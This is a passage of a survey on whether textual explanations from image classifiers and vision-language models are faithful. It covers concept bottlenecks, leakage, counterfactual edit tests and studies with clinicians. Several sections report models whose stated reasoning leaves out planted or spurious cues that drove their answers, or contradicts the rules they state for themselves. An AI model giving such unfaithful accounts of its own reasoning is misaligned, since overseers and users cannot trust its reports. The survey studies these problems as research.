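Two smaller experiments are better evidence that the descriptions can matter. In one, the researchers added pictures of the word game Wordle and of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Both became famous after CLIP was trained. Searching by GPT-3's descriptions found all the pictures, while searching by name found one of the ship and none of the game. In the other experiment, the researchers edited the description "a groom wearing a tuxedo" to allow for a dashiki or a kimono, and the classifier then recognised more weddings from outside the West.

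### Random words in place of descriptions

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the content of the descriptions explains the gain in accuracy. Its system, WaffleCLIP, replaces GPT-3's descriptions with nonsense and keeps the rest of the method the same. Each class gets 30 texts, half with random words such as "foot loud" and half with random characters, so CLIP compares the picture with texts such as "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m."

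The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for ViT-B/32.

| What follows the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| random words and characters | 58.57% |
| one random set of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of another class | 55.03% |

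On one version of CLIP, nonsense descriptions improved accuracy as much as real ones. On two other versions, the real descriptions did better by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over several texts, which gives a steadier estimate of where a class lies in CLIP's embedding space.

Roth and colleagues also measured a smaller gain from descriptions than Menon and Vondrick did. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 62.01% without descriptions to 63.12% with them, a gain of 1.1 points instead of 4.5. The baseline in this test used the standard prompt "A photo of a", whereas Menon and Vondrick apparently compared pictures with the class name alone. Most of the original improvement therefore seems to come from the wording of the prompt.

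WaffleCLIP also computes its label only from the listed scores, which is not enough to make an explanation faithful. For example, "heron, because it has jmhj, !J#m" correctly identifies the scores that produced the label but gives the reader no information about the picture.

The last row of the table shows that descriptions have some effect, since the wrong ones lowered accuracy, though mostly on certain datasets. For satellite pictures, accuracy dropped from 43.29% to 33.63%. For the CUB birds, another species' descriptions worked about as well on average as a species' own (52.52% and 52.47%). GPT-3's descriptions still affected individual pictures, changing more of plain CLIP's labels than nonsense did, some for the better and some for the worse.

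*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) argues that descriptions do help if they are well chosen. The descriptions for each class are selected using feedback from CLIP's own embedding space, then tested without averaging over texts that contain the class name. The paper reports gains in this setting too, which the steadying effect of repeated names can't explain. This is good evidence that well-chosen descriptions distinguish their classes for CLIP, but it doesn't show whether CLIP responds to the features they name.

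### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses descriptions that don't contain class names. It scores a picture on each concept in a shared list, and a linear layer then computes a score for every class from those concept scores. The contribution of "long neck" to the "heron" score is the concept's score times its weight for that class. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using training pictures that people had labelled with the concepts. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on birds and on knee X-rays.

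Labelling pictures with concepts is expensive, so later versions allow concepts that nobody has labelled by hand. In label-free bottlenecks, introduced in 2023, a language model writes the list of concepts and CLIP's similarity scores replace the human labels. Sammani and colleagues object to this reliance on CLIP, as they do with Text-To-Concept. Their CLIP-free version uses TextUnlock to map a classifier's features to text vectors. It compares the mapped vector with 20,000 common English words, after removing class names, their synonyms and broader terms such as "fish" for a shark. The weights need no training, because the weight between a word and a class is the similarity of their two text vectors. A converted ResNet-50 reached 73.9% on ImageNet, down from 76.1%, and the best of the 40 or so converted classifiers reached 86.4%.

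In matrix form, the class scores are

$$S = m(z)\,C^{\top}C\,U^{\top}$$

where *m(z)* is the mapped vector, the rows of *C* are the word vectors and the rows of *U* are the class-name vectors. Sammani and colleagues point out that if *C*ᵀ*C* were the identity matrix, the words would drop out and leave the classifier they started from. They take this as a sign that the bottleneck preserves the classifier's basic reasoning.

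The formula also supports a less favourable reading, since it suggests that using meaningless concepts should reduce accuracy very little, perhaps less than using English words does. If 20,000 random directions replaced the word vectors, *C*ᵀ*C* would be close to a multiple of the identity, which hardly changes the ranking of the classes. The text encoder's vectors have only 384 numbers, so 20,000 scores are hardly a bottleneck.

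The researchers also tested the concepts by switching them off. A language model had written five concepts for each of ten ImageNet classes. When the researchers set the five concepts for a picture's own class to zero, the ResNet-50 version's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 76.0%. The drop is evidence that the concepts matter, as the researchers say, but the model still classified about three in four pictures correctly using only the 45 concepts written for the other nine classes.

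### How a score can carry more than its name

Researchers call this kind of hidden information "leakage". Suppose a bottleneck has to tell herons from storks. Both have long necks, so the true answer to "long neck?" can't separate them. But if the model gives herons a score of about 0.91 and storks about 0.95, the final layer can use the difference. The explanation will then list "long neck", even though some other information about the birds decided the label.

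*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by the inequality

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

where *Y* is the class, *C_i* the true value of a concept, *Ĉ_i* the model's score for it, and *I* the amount of information that one carries about the other. Scores can also carry too much information about other concepts, as when "long neck" rises with "grey plumage" by more than the birds warrant.

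A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed leakage for four designs, and one of them, ECBM, scored near zero on both measures because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Random concepts can work because their scores may together preserve all the information in the feature vector. Suppose a classifier uses two features, and its heron logit is the first one. For a picture with features *z* = (4, 3), the logit is 4. We could replace the features with two arbitrary mixtures, their sum, 7, labeled "red beak", and their difference, 1, labeled "webbed feet". Half of "red beak" plus half of "webbed feet" is 4, the original logit, and the same formula works for every picture. The bottleneck would match the original classifier exactly, but its explanations would refer to beaks and feet, which neither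 score measures.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove that if the features vary in only *m* independent directions and the classifier's head is linear, then *m* or more random mixtures of the features are enough to rebuild them and recover every prediction. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, but random concepts also reached competitive accuracy in their experiments. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), cited by De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also reports similar accuracy after replacing the concepts with random words.

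Trained models vary in how much they depend on hidden information. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with that of a second classifier given only the model's concept scores. For an ordinary bottleneck, the gap was 3.6 points in one setting, and part of that may come from differences in training. The audit also covered concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector as well as a score. Predicting the species from the vectors was more accurate than using the scores, by 5.3 points in one setting and 16.3 in another. This gap reflects information missing from the listed scores, whereas in the stork example the information is hidden inside a score.

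*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) looked for gender information in a bottleneck built on CLIP by measuring how much the classifier amplified gender bias. The bottleneck scored 8.19%, only slightly lower than a network without one (8.68%) and higher than CLIP itself (7.12%), although most of its concepts had nothing to do with gender. The paper plausibly suggests leakage as a cause. A short list of concepts may also explain little of this model's prediction. For one picture, the 25 largest contributions alone gave the label "cooking", and the correct label, "frying", came second.

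### Making a score match its name

One remedy is to let each decision use only a few concepts. De Santis and colleagues describe two measures of this, the number of effective concepts and their own extension of it, the number of contributing concepts, which is calculated for each decision. Capping the number solves the "frying" problem, because a short list can then be the whole explanation. It also makes it harder to rebuild the features from scrambled scores. But a single score can still leak information, and one was enough in the heron and stork example.

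De Santis and colleagues also change the source of the concepts, using a sparse autoencoder to find patterns that a trained classifier has already learned. GPT-4.1 names each pattern after seeing ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. Because they regard each name as only a hypothesis, they have GPT-4.1 mark the named feature as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures spread across the classes. They then train a new concept layer on those labels rather than using the original pattern as the concept. They report higher accuracy than earlier bottlenecks with equally few concepts per decision, along with better concept predictions. Like MILAN's captions, the names come from pictures, so they can include an unexpected cue. But the final layers are new, so the explanations apply to the new model and only approximate the old one.

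*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises leakage directly during training. It reports much less leakage and more accurate concept scores than a label-free bottleneck, usually with little loss of classification accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues set accuracy aside and ask whether each score agrees with the true presence of its concept in the pictures the classifier has to handle. They identify two common reasons why it may not:

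- The concept layer may have learned from a different collection of pictures. As a warning sign, they train a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. If this is easy, the concept scores are less likely to carry over.
- A vision-language model may have supplied wrong concept labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but consistent ones do not, for example if the model always reports "sky" and "clouds" together. They therefore measure how systematic the errors are.

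They report that these checks detect failures that measuring accuracy does not. But they define the best score as the one that most accurately estimates, on average over the task's pictures, whether the concept is present. Such an estimate can use a correlated cue, as the aligner does, so a "long neck" score could pass the test even if the lake had raised it. Editing the lake out of the picture would reveal its effect on the score.

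### The right label for the right reason

Other work tests whether CLIP-based models choose reasons that people accept. In 2023, Mao, Teotia and colleagues introduced "doubly right" recognition, in which a model succeeds only if both its label and its reason are correct. Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025) report in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* that the pictures in the doubly right benchmark came from image searches such as "A photo of a cat which has large round eyes". Each picture had only one accepted reason, so a model that gave another true reason got no credit.

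Rasekh and colleagues therefore used an object detector, under human supervision, to find more reasons in the pictures, which raised the average to three per picture. They score each picture by the share of accepted reasons that the model finds, and separate the results by whether the model's label was right. The main score, RR, counts this share only when the label is also right.

They also found a flaw in earlier methods, which gave CLIP texts such as "A photo of a cat because there is a furry body" and treated the result as the probability of the label given the reason. Real probabilities must satisfy

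$$P(c\mid x)\,P(r\mid c,x)=P(r\mid x)\,P(c\mid r,x)$$

for a picture *x*, class *c* and reason *r*. At the setting where they consider the test most valid, the left side was more than four times the right side on every dataset. CLIP evidently does not treat what follows "because" as a condition.

Their own method averages the image's vector with the vectors of the chosen reasons, giving each equal weight, and picks the class that best fits the result. The reasons therefore influence the label, but the possible labels also influence the choice of reasons, because the method picks each reason partly for how probable it makes some class.

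Without fine-tuning on the new benchmark, this method had the highest RR on five of the six datasets. On the ImageNet version, its RR was 8.35, compared with 2.92 for the doubly right method and 4.83 for a later one. But it labeled only 29% of those pictures correctly, compared with 60% and 56% for the other two, according to totals calculated from the published figures. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 41%.

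Like other comparisons with human-approved reasons, these scores measure whether a reason is correct for the object, not whether it is faithful. If a model classified a heron correctly by relying on the water, but its explanation listed the bird's neck and plumage, the result would still count as "doubly right".

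## Vision-language models explaining their own answers

Users can ask a vision-language model (VLM) why it gave an answer or why another classifier chose a label. The VLM has much less information to work from when explaining another classifier's choice.

### Commenting on another classifier

Suppose someone shows a VLM the photograph of the heron in the lake and asks why a classifier labelled it "heron". The VLM receives the picture and the label, but not the classifier's feature vector, class weights or scores on other pictures. Apart from random variation, it will therefore give the same explanation whether the classifier relies on the water or the neck. Even the 2016 bird generator received the classifier's feature vector, as does the explainer that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained.

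The reply is therefore a guess based on what usually identifies a heron. A VLM that has learned about biased training sets might guess "water" and be right, but someone would have to edit the lake out of the image and rerun the classifier to check. MAIA and SAIA can do more than guess because their VLMs run experiments on the classifier.

### Explaining its own answer

When a vision-language model explains its own answer, the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, as in NLX-GPT. The explanation could therefore draw on information that isn't available from outside the model, but the model could also compose a likely reason from the image and the answer, as it would for another classifier's label.

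Experiments with text-only models have produced conflicting results on whether a model's explanations of its own answers are better than another model's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage, among models trained for the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports none. After training on the same data, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Even when a model's own explanation is better than another model's, it can still be wrong.

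### Editing the feature that the model cites

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat a VLM's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by editing the picture. Their method, EDCT, has four stages:

1. The VLM answers a question about a picture. A follow-up prompt then asks for the reason, based on the most important visual feature.
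2. A language model picks out the feature that supposedly led to the answer and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction, ideally without altering anything else.
4. The VLM receives the edited picture with the original question, and answers and explains again. A language model judges the result.

The judge gives two scores, each 0 or 1. The prediction change score (PCS) is 1 if the new answer fits the edit. The concept consistency score (NCC) is 1 if the new explanation reflects the edit. Their product is the counterfactual consistency score:

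$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{PCS}\times\mathrm{NCC}$$

A model therefore gets credit only if it passes on both. The method can average over several cited features, but the experiments used one edit per picture. The table shows average scores on 120 examples from OK-VQA, a collection of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge to answer.

| Model | PCS | NCC | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct-11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
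| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

The last column is higher than the product of the two averages because the scores usually agree. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 95% of the new answers that passed came with a new explanation that also passed.

Ding and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.042 for Gemini's CCS. With 120 pass-or-fail results, the choice of examples alone would produce an interval of about ±0.08, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

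The scores also depend on which language model writes the edit instructions and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both, but 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did, about the same as InternVL3-14B scored with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop could come from either task. Changing the image editor moved the score by at most 0.03. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model, but a higher score isn't evidence of better judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro also belongs to the same family as the top-scoring VLM, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges.

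### What a high score leaves open

In one example, Ding and colleagues asked a VLM for a cat's breed. It answered "Domestic Shorthair" and cited the coat pattern. The editor then gave the cat the dark face, ears and tail of a Siamese. The VLM identified the new breed, and the case scored 1.

This edit changed the correct answer, so the test partly measured whether the VLM can recognise a Siamese cat. A VLM that gave its first answer only as a default for ordinary cats would also have passed. Hiding the coat would have tested the original explanation better, because it would remove the cited evidence without adding evidence for another breed.

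The second explanation adds little evidence about what caused the VLM's answer, because it concerns the second picture. The VLM gets the point for correctly describing Siamese markings, regardless of what caused it to answer "Domestic Shorthair".

A score of 0 is also ambiguous. In another example, the VLM answered "Rugby" and cited the oval ball. After an edit to make the ball round, it again answered "Rugby" and cited an oval ball. If the edit worked, the VLM misdescribed the ball, which is a serious fault but may be a fault of perception. The ball's shape may also have been a redundant cue, with the rest of the scene enough to produce the answer. If the edit failed, the judge could not detect that, because its prompt contains only text.

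EDCT doesn't test features the explanation leaves out. A VLM that relies on both the neck and the lake to recognise a heron can score 1 by citing only the neck. Ding and colleagues also don't report how often answers change after edits to features the VLM didn't cite. If those edits changed the answers just as often, a high CCS would not be evidence that the explanations picked out the right features.

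### Planting a cue and reading the reasons

Other researchers plant a cue that they know affects the answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. They put some cues in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside one option, and others in the picture, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or left it out.

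Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step cited the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even these reasoning models cited visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever cited the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested 12 VLMs on two classification tasks with real spurious cues. The results on Waterbirds were surprisingly good, and the table shows four of them.

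| Model | Accuracy, background matches bird | Accuracy, background does not match | Reasoning that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97% | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% |

A VLM of this kind might well mention the lake behind the heron, but it might also do so when the lake had not affected its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited the background, although its accuracy fell by only seven points when the background did not match the bird, so the background probably made no difference to the label for many pictures.

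On CelebA, the task was to say whether a person's hair was blond, and the spurious cue was gender. Eleven of the twelve models never gave gender as a reason, and the other did so in 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Using habitat to identify a bird is sensible in a way that using gender to judge hair color is not. If they are right, explanations will tend to leave out the biases that developers most need to find. But gender also influenced answers less than habitat did. The accuracy gap on CelebA was at most 10 points and was reversed for one model, while on Waterbirds it ranged from 7 to 64 points.

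A model can mention misleading cues more often without resisting them better. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures of polygons whose colour it had named correctly without any cue. When marks in the picture endorsed a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 cases and did not mention the marks in 40 of them. When a misleading sentence accompanied the marks, it chose the wrong colour in 49 cases but mentioned neither cue in only 6 of them. In 35 of the 49, it mentioned the sentence but not the marks, so a reader would find the explanation unusually candid even though it left out the visual cue.

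Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested newer commercial models with both cues present. The models had to name a polygon's colour, name the colour of a recoloured object in a photograph, and compare pictures by art style or visual similarity. Each row covers only pictures the model had handled correctly without cues.

| Model | Task | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning a cue |
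|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| gpt-6-luna | recoloured objects | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| gpt-6-luna | picture comparison | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | recoloured objects | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | picture comparison | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

The samples are small and the protocols differ, so the table isn't a basis for ranking the models. It does show that the same model can mention a cue in none of its errors on one task and in half of its errors on another.

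### Reasons before or after the answer

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, found that reasons given after an answer were more faithful than reasoning written before it, even though only the earlier text can influence the answer.

They removed one small object from each of several thousand pictures. A separate model chose the objects without seeing the tested VLM's explanation, so the test also covers objects that the explanation omits. The effect of a removal is

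$$\text{shift}=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-p'_k|$$

where *p_k* and *p'_k* are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit. If removing a backpack changes the probabilities of four answers from 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% to 50%, 40%, 5% and 5%, the shift is 0.20. The final measure is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether an explanation mentions the object. It is high if explanations mention the objects that matter and omit the others.

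For questions about everyday photographs, the average correlation over eight VLMs was 0.303 when the explanation came after the answer and 0.200 when it came before. For judging whether a picture supports a statement, the average was 0.264 after and 0.129 before. Every model had a higher correlation on both tasks when it explained afterwards, but a correlation of 0.3 is weak.

Part of the gap may come from noise. As a control, Menzat and colleagues had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, the average shift was 0.035 after redrawing alone and 0.096 after a removal. When it reasoned first, the shifts were 0.079 and 0.138, respectively. Redrawing alone therefore shifted its answers more when it reasoned first, perhaps because it writes different reasoning for the new picture. This extra variation would lower the correlation even if the stated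 reasons were equally faithful.

A VLM's reasoning may also come too late to affect its answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked the probability of each answer while 18 VLMs reasoned about science and mathematics questions with pictures (*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The eventual answer was often already the most probable one before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly reinforced it. But on mathematics problems with diagrams, the accuracy of models trained to reason rose steadily as the researchers let them use more of their reasoning, while the accuracy of the other models hardly changed.

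Even when a model's reasoning changes its answer, what the reasoning says about the image may not be the cause. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, supplying the beginning of its reply. The model got 3 right when given the reasoning it had originally written under those cues, and 30 right when given reasoning it had written without them. Given only the answer from the cue-free run, it got 38 right. When the researchers removed the answer from the cue-free reasoning, it got 1 right. The remaining text was mostly generic, so more specific observations might have helped, but in this test the reasoning seems to have helped mainly because it named an answer.

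Asking models to give visual evidence and mention any cues before answering didn't reliably help either. In 12 comparisons, the number of answers that followed the misleading cue rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

### Judges, and tests that need none

In most of these studies, a language model labels what each explanation mentions. This works best for narrow questions. Rahimiakbar and colleagues' model matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 decisions about whether a text mentions a cue. Menzat and colleagues used a model to check whether an explanation mentioned the removed object, and it was right in 92% of the cases they audited.

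Judgments about a VLM's reasoning are less stable when the question is harder. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues asked one VLM to read another's reasoning and decide whether the answer came mainly from the text or the picture. When they used a different VLM as the judge, the scores were lower for every model tested. The replacement was about as good as the first judge at detecting the influence of a hint it had been told to look for, but in practice nobody tells the judge which cue to look for.

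Some tests avoid judges by comparing a model's claim directly with its behaviour. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked VLMs how much of an object must be a given colour before they would call it that colour. The models then named the colours of partly coloured line drawings. If a model sets the threshold at 50% but calls an apple with 30% red pixels "red", its answer contradicts its stated rule.

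GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a familiar colour. It estimated the share of coloured pixels accurately when asked, so poor perception doesn't explain these violations. GPT-5 tended to overestimate the share, so some of its violations may be measurement errors. Nemitz and colleagues explain similar violations by people in the same way. But all five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for abstract shapes with comparable amounts of colour, while people showed no such difference. An object's usual colour, such as red for apples, apparently affected the models' answers even though their stated rules did not include it.

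Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict the effect of missing information. One task was to classify films by genre from a plot summary and a poster. Each model received only one of these, gave its answer, and predicted what it would answer with both. The researchers then supplied both. The study covered four tasks, giving 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In 78 of them, the model's answers changed more often than it had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

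For films, the median rate of actual changes was 70.1%, while the median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on any task. The film figure is probably high because any difference in the set of genres, such as one added genre, counted as a change. The prompt described repeating the current answer as normal when the missing input would add nothing. In a follow-up with two of the models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0% without that remark, but in most settings answers still changed more often than predicted.

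Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both the poster and the plot summary and asked what they would have answered with each one alone. According to the models' answers, 48.8% of the films would have received the same genres from the plot summary alone but not from the poster alone. When the researchers supplied each input separately, this was true of 25.5%.

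## What people do with textual explanations

Someone who reads an explanation usually has a decision to make, such as whether to accept a diagnosis. Ratings of how convincing a text sounds don't show whether it improves that decision, so some studies measure the decisions themselves. One risk they look for is over-reliance, which *Believing without Seeing* (2025) defines as the fraction of interactions in which a user believes a wrong prediction. Under-reliance means disbelieving a correct one.

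### Chest X-rays with four kinds of advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 medical students and doctors who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, they saw some patient information and one finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia, and rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a text explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but all four used the same classifier.

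The texts came from a generator much like the 2016 bird system. A convolutional network turns the X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid of features, which the classifier pools to predict the findings. A transformer takes the same grid and the predicted finding and writes the reason. It learned this from sentences in hospital radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence. The transformer has no access to the class weights either, so its texts may not mention what caused the prediction.

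To judge correctness, three experienced radiologists decided by majority whether each suggested finding was present and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. From 160 rated cases, Kayser and colleagues chose 80 so that the AI was right in 70% of them and the explanation scores were spread as evenly as possible. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists rated how well the explanation pointed to signs that would matter for the suggested finding. An explanation could therefore be largely correct and still support a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the air sacs of the lung, and its explanation was rated highly.

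Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with a heatmap alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. If the text accompanying wrong advice had a comparatively high rating, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

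Text alone did better than the other explanations only when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Accuracy was then 6.6 points higher than with a heatmap and 5.7 points higher than with text and a heatmap together. This probably reflects the same tendency to agree with the AI, which leads to the right answer when the AI is right. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text alone and 63.8% in the other conditions.

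When a good explanation accompanied correct advice or a poor one accompanied wrong advice, combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone. This benefit remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, though some of the study's other effects did not.

Participants' opinions did not match these results. They ranked text alone first on average and heatmaps alone last. They also estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

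### Gains that come from agreeing more

A larger experiment shows that a text can improve decisions on average without revealing anything about the classifier. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. A classifier supplied a diagnosis, and the vision-language model GPT-4V wrote a reason for it, whether or not it was right. Other participants saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence, or both of these plus a heatmap or similar pictures.

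The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgments without AI.

| What accompanied the diagnosis | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each participant saw 12 pictures, and the classifier labelled 10 of them correctly. The average gain was therefore 7.7 points with text and 4.8 points with confidence only. Compared with showing confidence only, text added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted another 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, text would give the larger average gain for any classifier that was right more than about 58% of the time. Text that only made people agree with the classifier more often would produce the same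 pattern.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between methods, but when the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell significantly more with text (p = 0.035).

Decisions improved by 7.7 points, but GPT-4V could only guess what had led to the diagnosis, so even a larger gain would not have shown that the texts named the right causes.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the classifier's diagnosis and confidence raised this by 25.8 points. When a textual explanation was added, the gain was only 17.7 points, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. The researchers attribute this to expertise, but accuracy was already so low without AI that it could not have fallen much.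 The study also tested 320 medical students on the same task, and they deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence for the role of expertise.

The physicians were less resistant to the AI's advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. With textual explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points, the largest increase of any method.

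### Favourable and null results

The most favourable recent result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. GPT-4 made the diagnoses itself rather than explaining another classifier's. One group of radiologists worked without help, while the others received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

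Radiologists who received GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the plain diagnosis. GPT-4's diagnoses were also slightly better when it reasoned, with 80% correct instead of 75%. The radiologists' advantage over the plain diagnosis remained after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it was not statistically significant in the cases where every version of GPT-4's output was right or every version was wrong, with 94.0% accuracy with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that excluding the other cases removes those in which the support made the most difference.

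One study concludes that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but the study's figures give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. Each rate comes from at most five cases, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Radiologists shown lists did much worse, adopting the first item 80% of the time when both it and its justification were wrong.

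Two studies of melanoma diagnosis also gave different results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested 116 clinicians with a system that locates established signs of melanoma in the image. Compared with AI advice alone, the explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the system and in their own diagnoses but did not improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The system in the first study points to a region as well as identifying a sign, so its results do not show the effect of the words alone. This could matter, since text worked better with a heatmap in the X-ray experiment.

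### Predicting what the model will do

All these experiments measure whether people reach the right diagnosis. Asking people to predict a model's output, including its mistakes, tests more directly whether they understand the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

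Forward simulation, like NLX-GPT's explain-predict test, is easy to pass when the text reveals the label. *WeNLEX* (2026), a study of chest X-ray explanations, therefore measures how often an observer reaches the classifier's prediction from the text alone, from the image alone, and from both. The comparison shows how much the text adds to the image, but the observer is another vision-language model in place of a person.

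Counterfactual simulation, in which readers predict how the classifier would label a changed image, comes much closer to testing a causal claim. For the water-dependent classifier, readers given the explanation "long neck and grey plumage" will wrongly expect a heron on a lawn to keep its label, while readers given "standing in shallow water" will correctly expect the label to change. An explanation that names the cause should therefore lead to better predictions, provided that readers understand it.

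*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment that controls how well the explanation matches the cause. Participants study time-series plots with heatmaps that show where a simulated AI found the evidence for its classification. The heatmap overlaps the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. In the test, participants predict the AI's classifications without the heatmaps. The medical experiments with text lack this control, because their correctness scores compare an explanation with the patient's image, not with what caused the classifier's prediction.

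The 65% of people who discovered the planted driving bias saw counterfactual images, so their success does not show that a textual explanation would have been enough to find a spurious cue.

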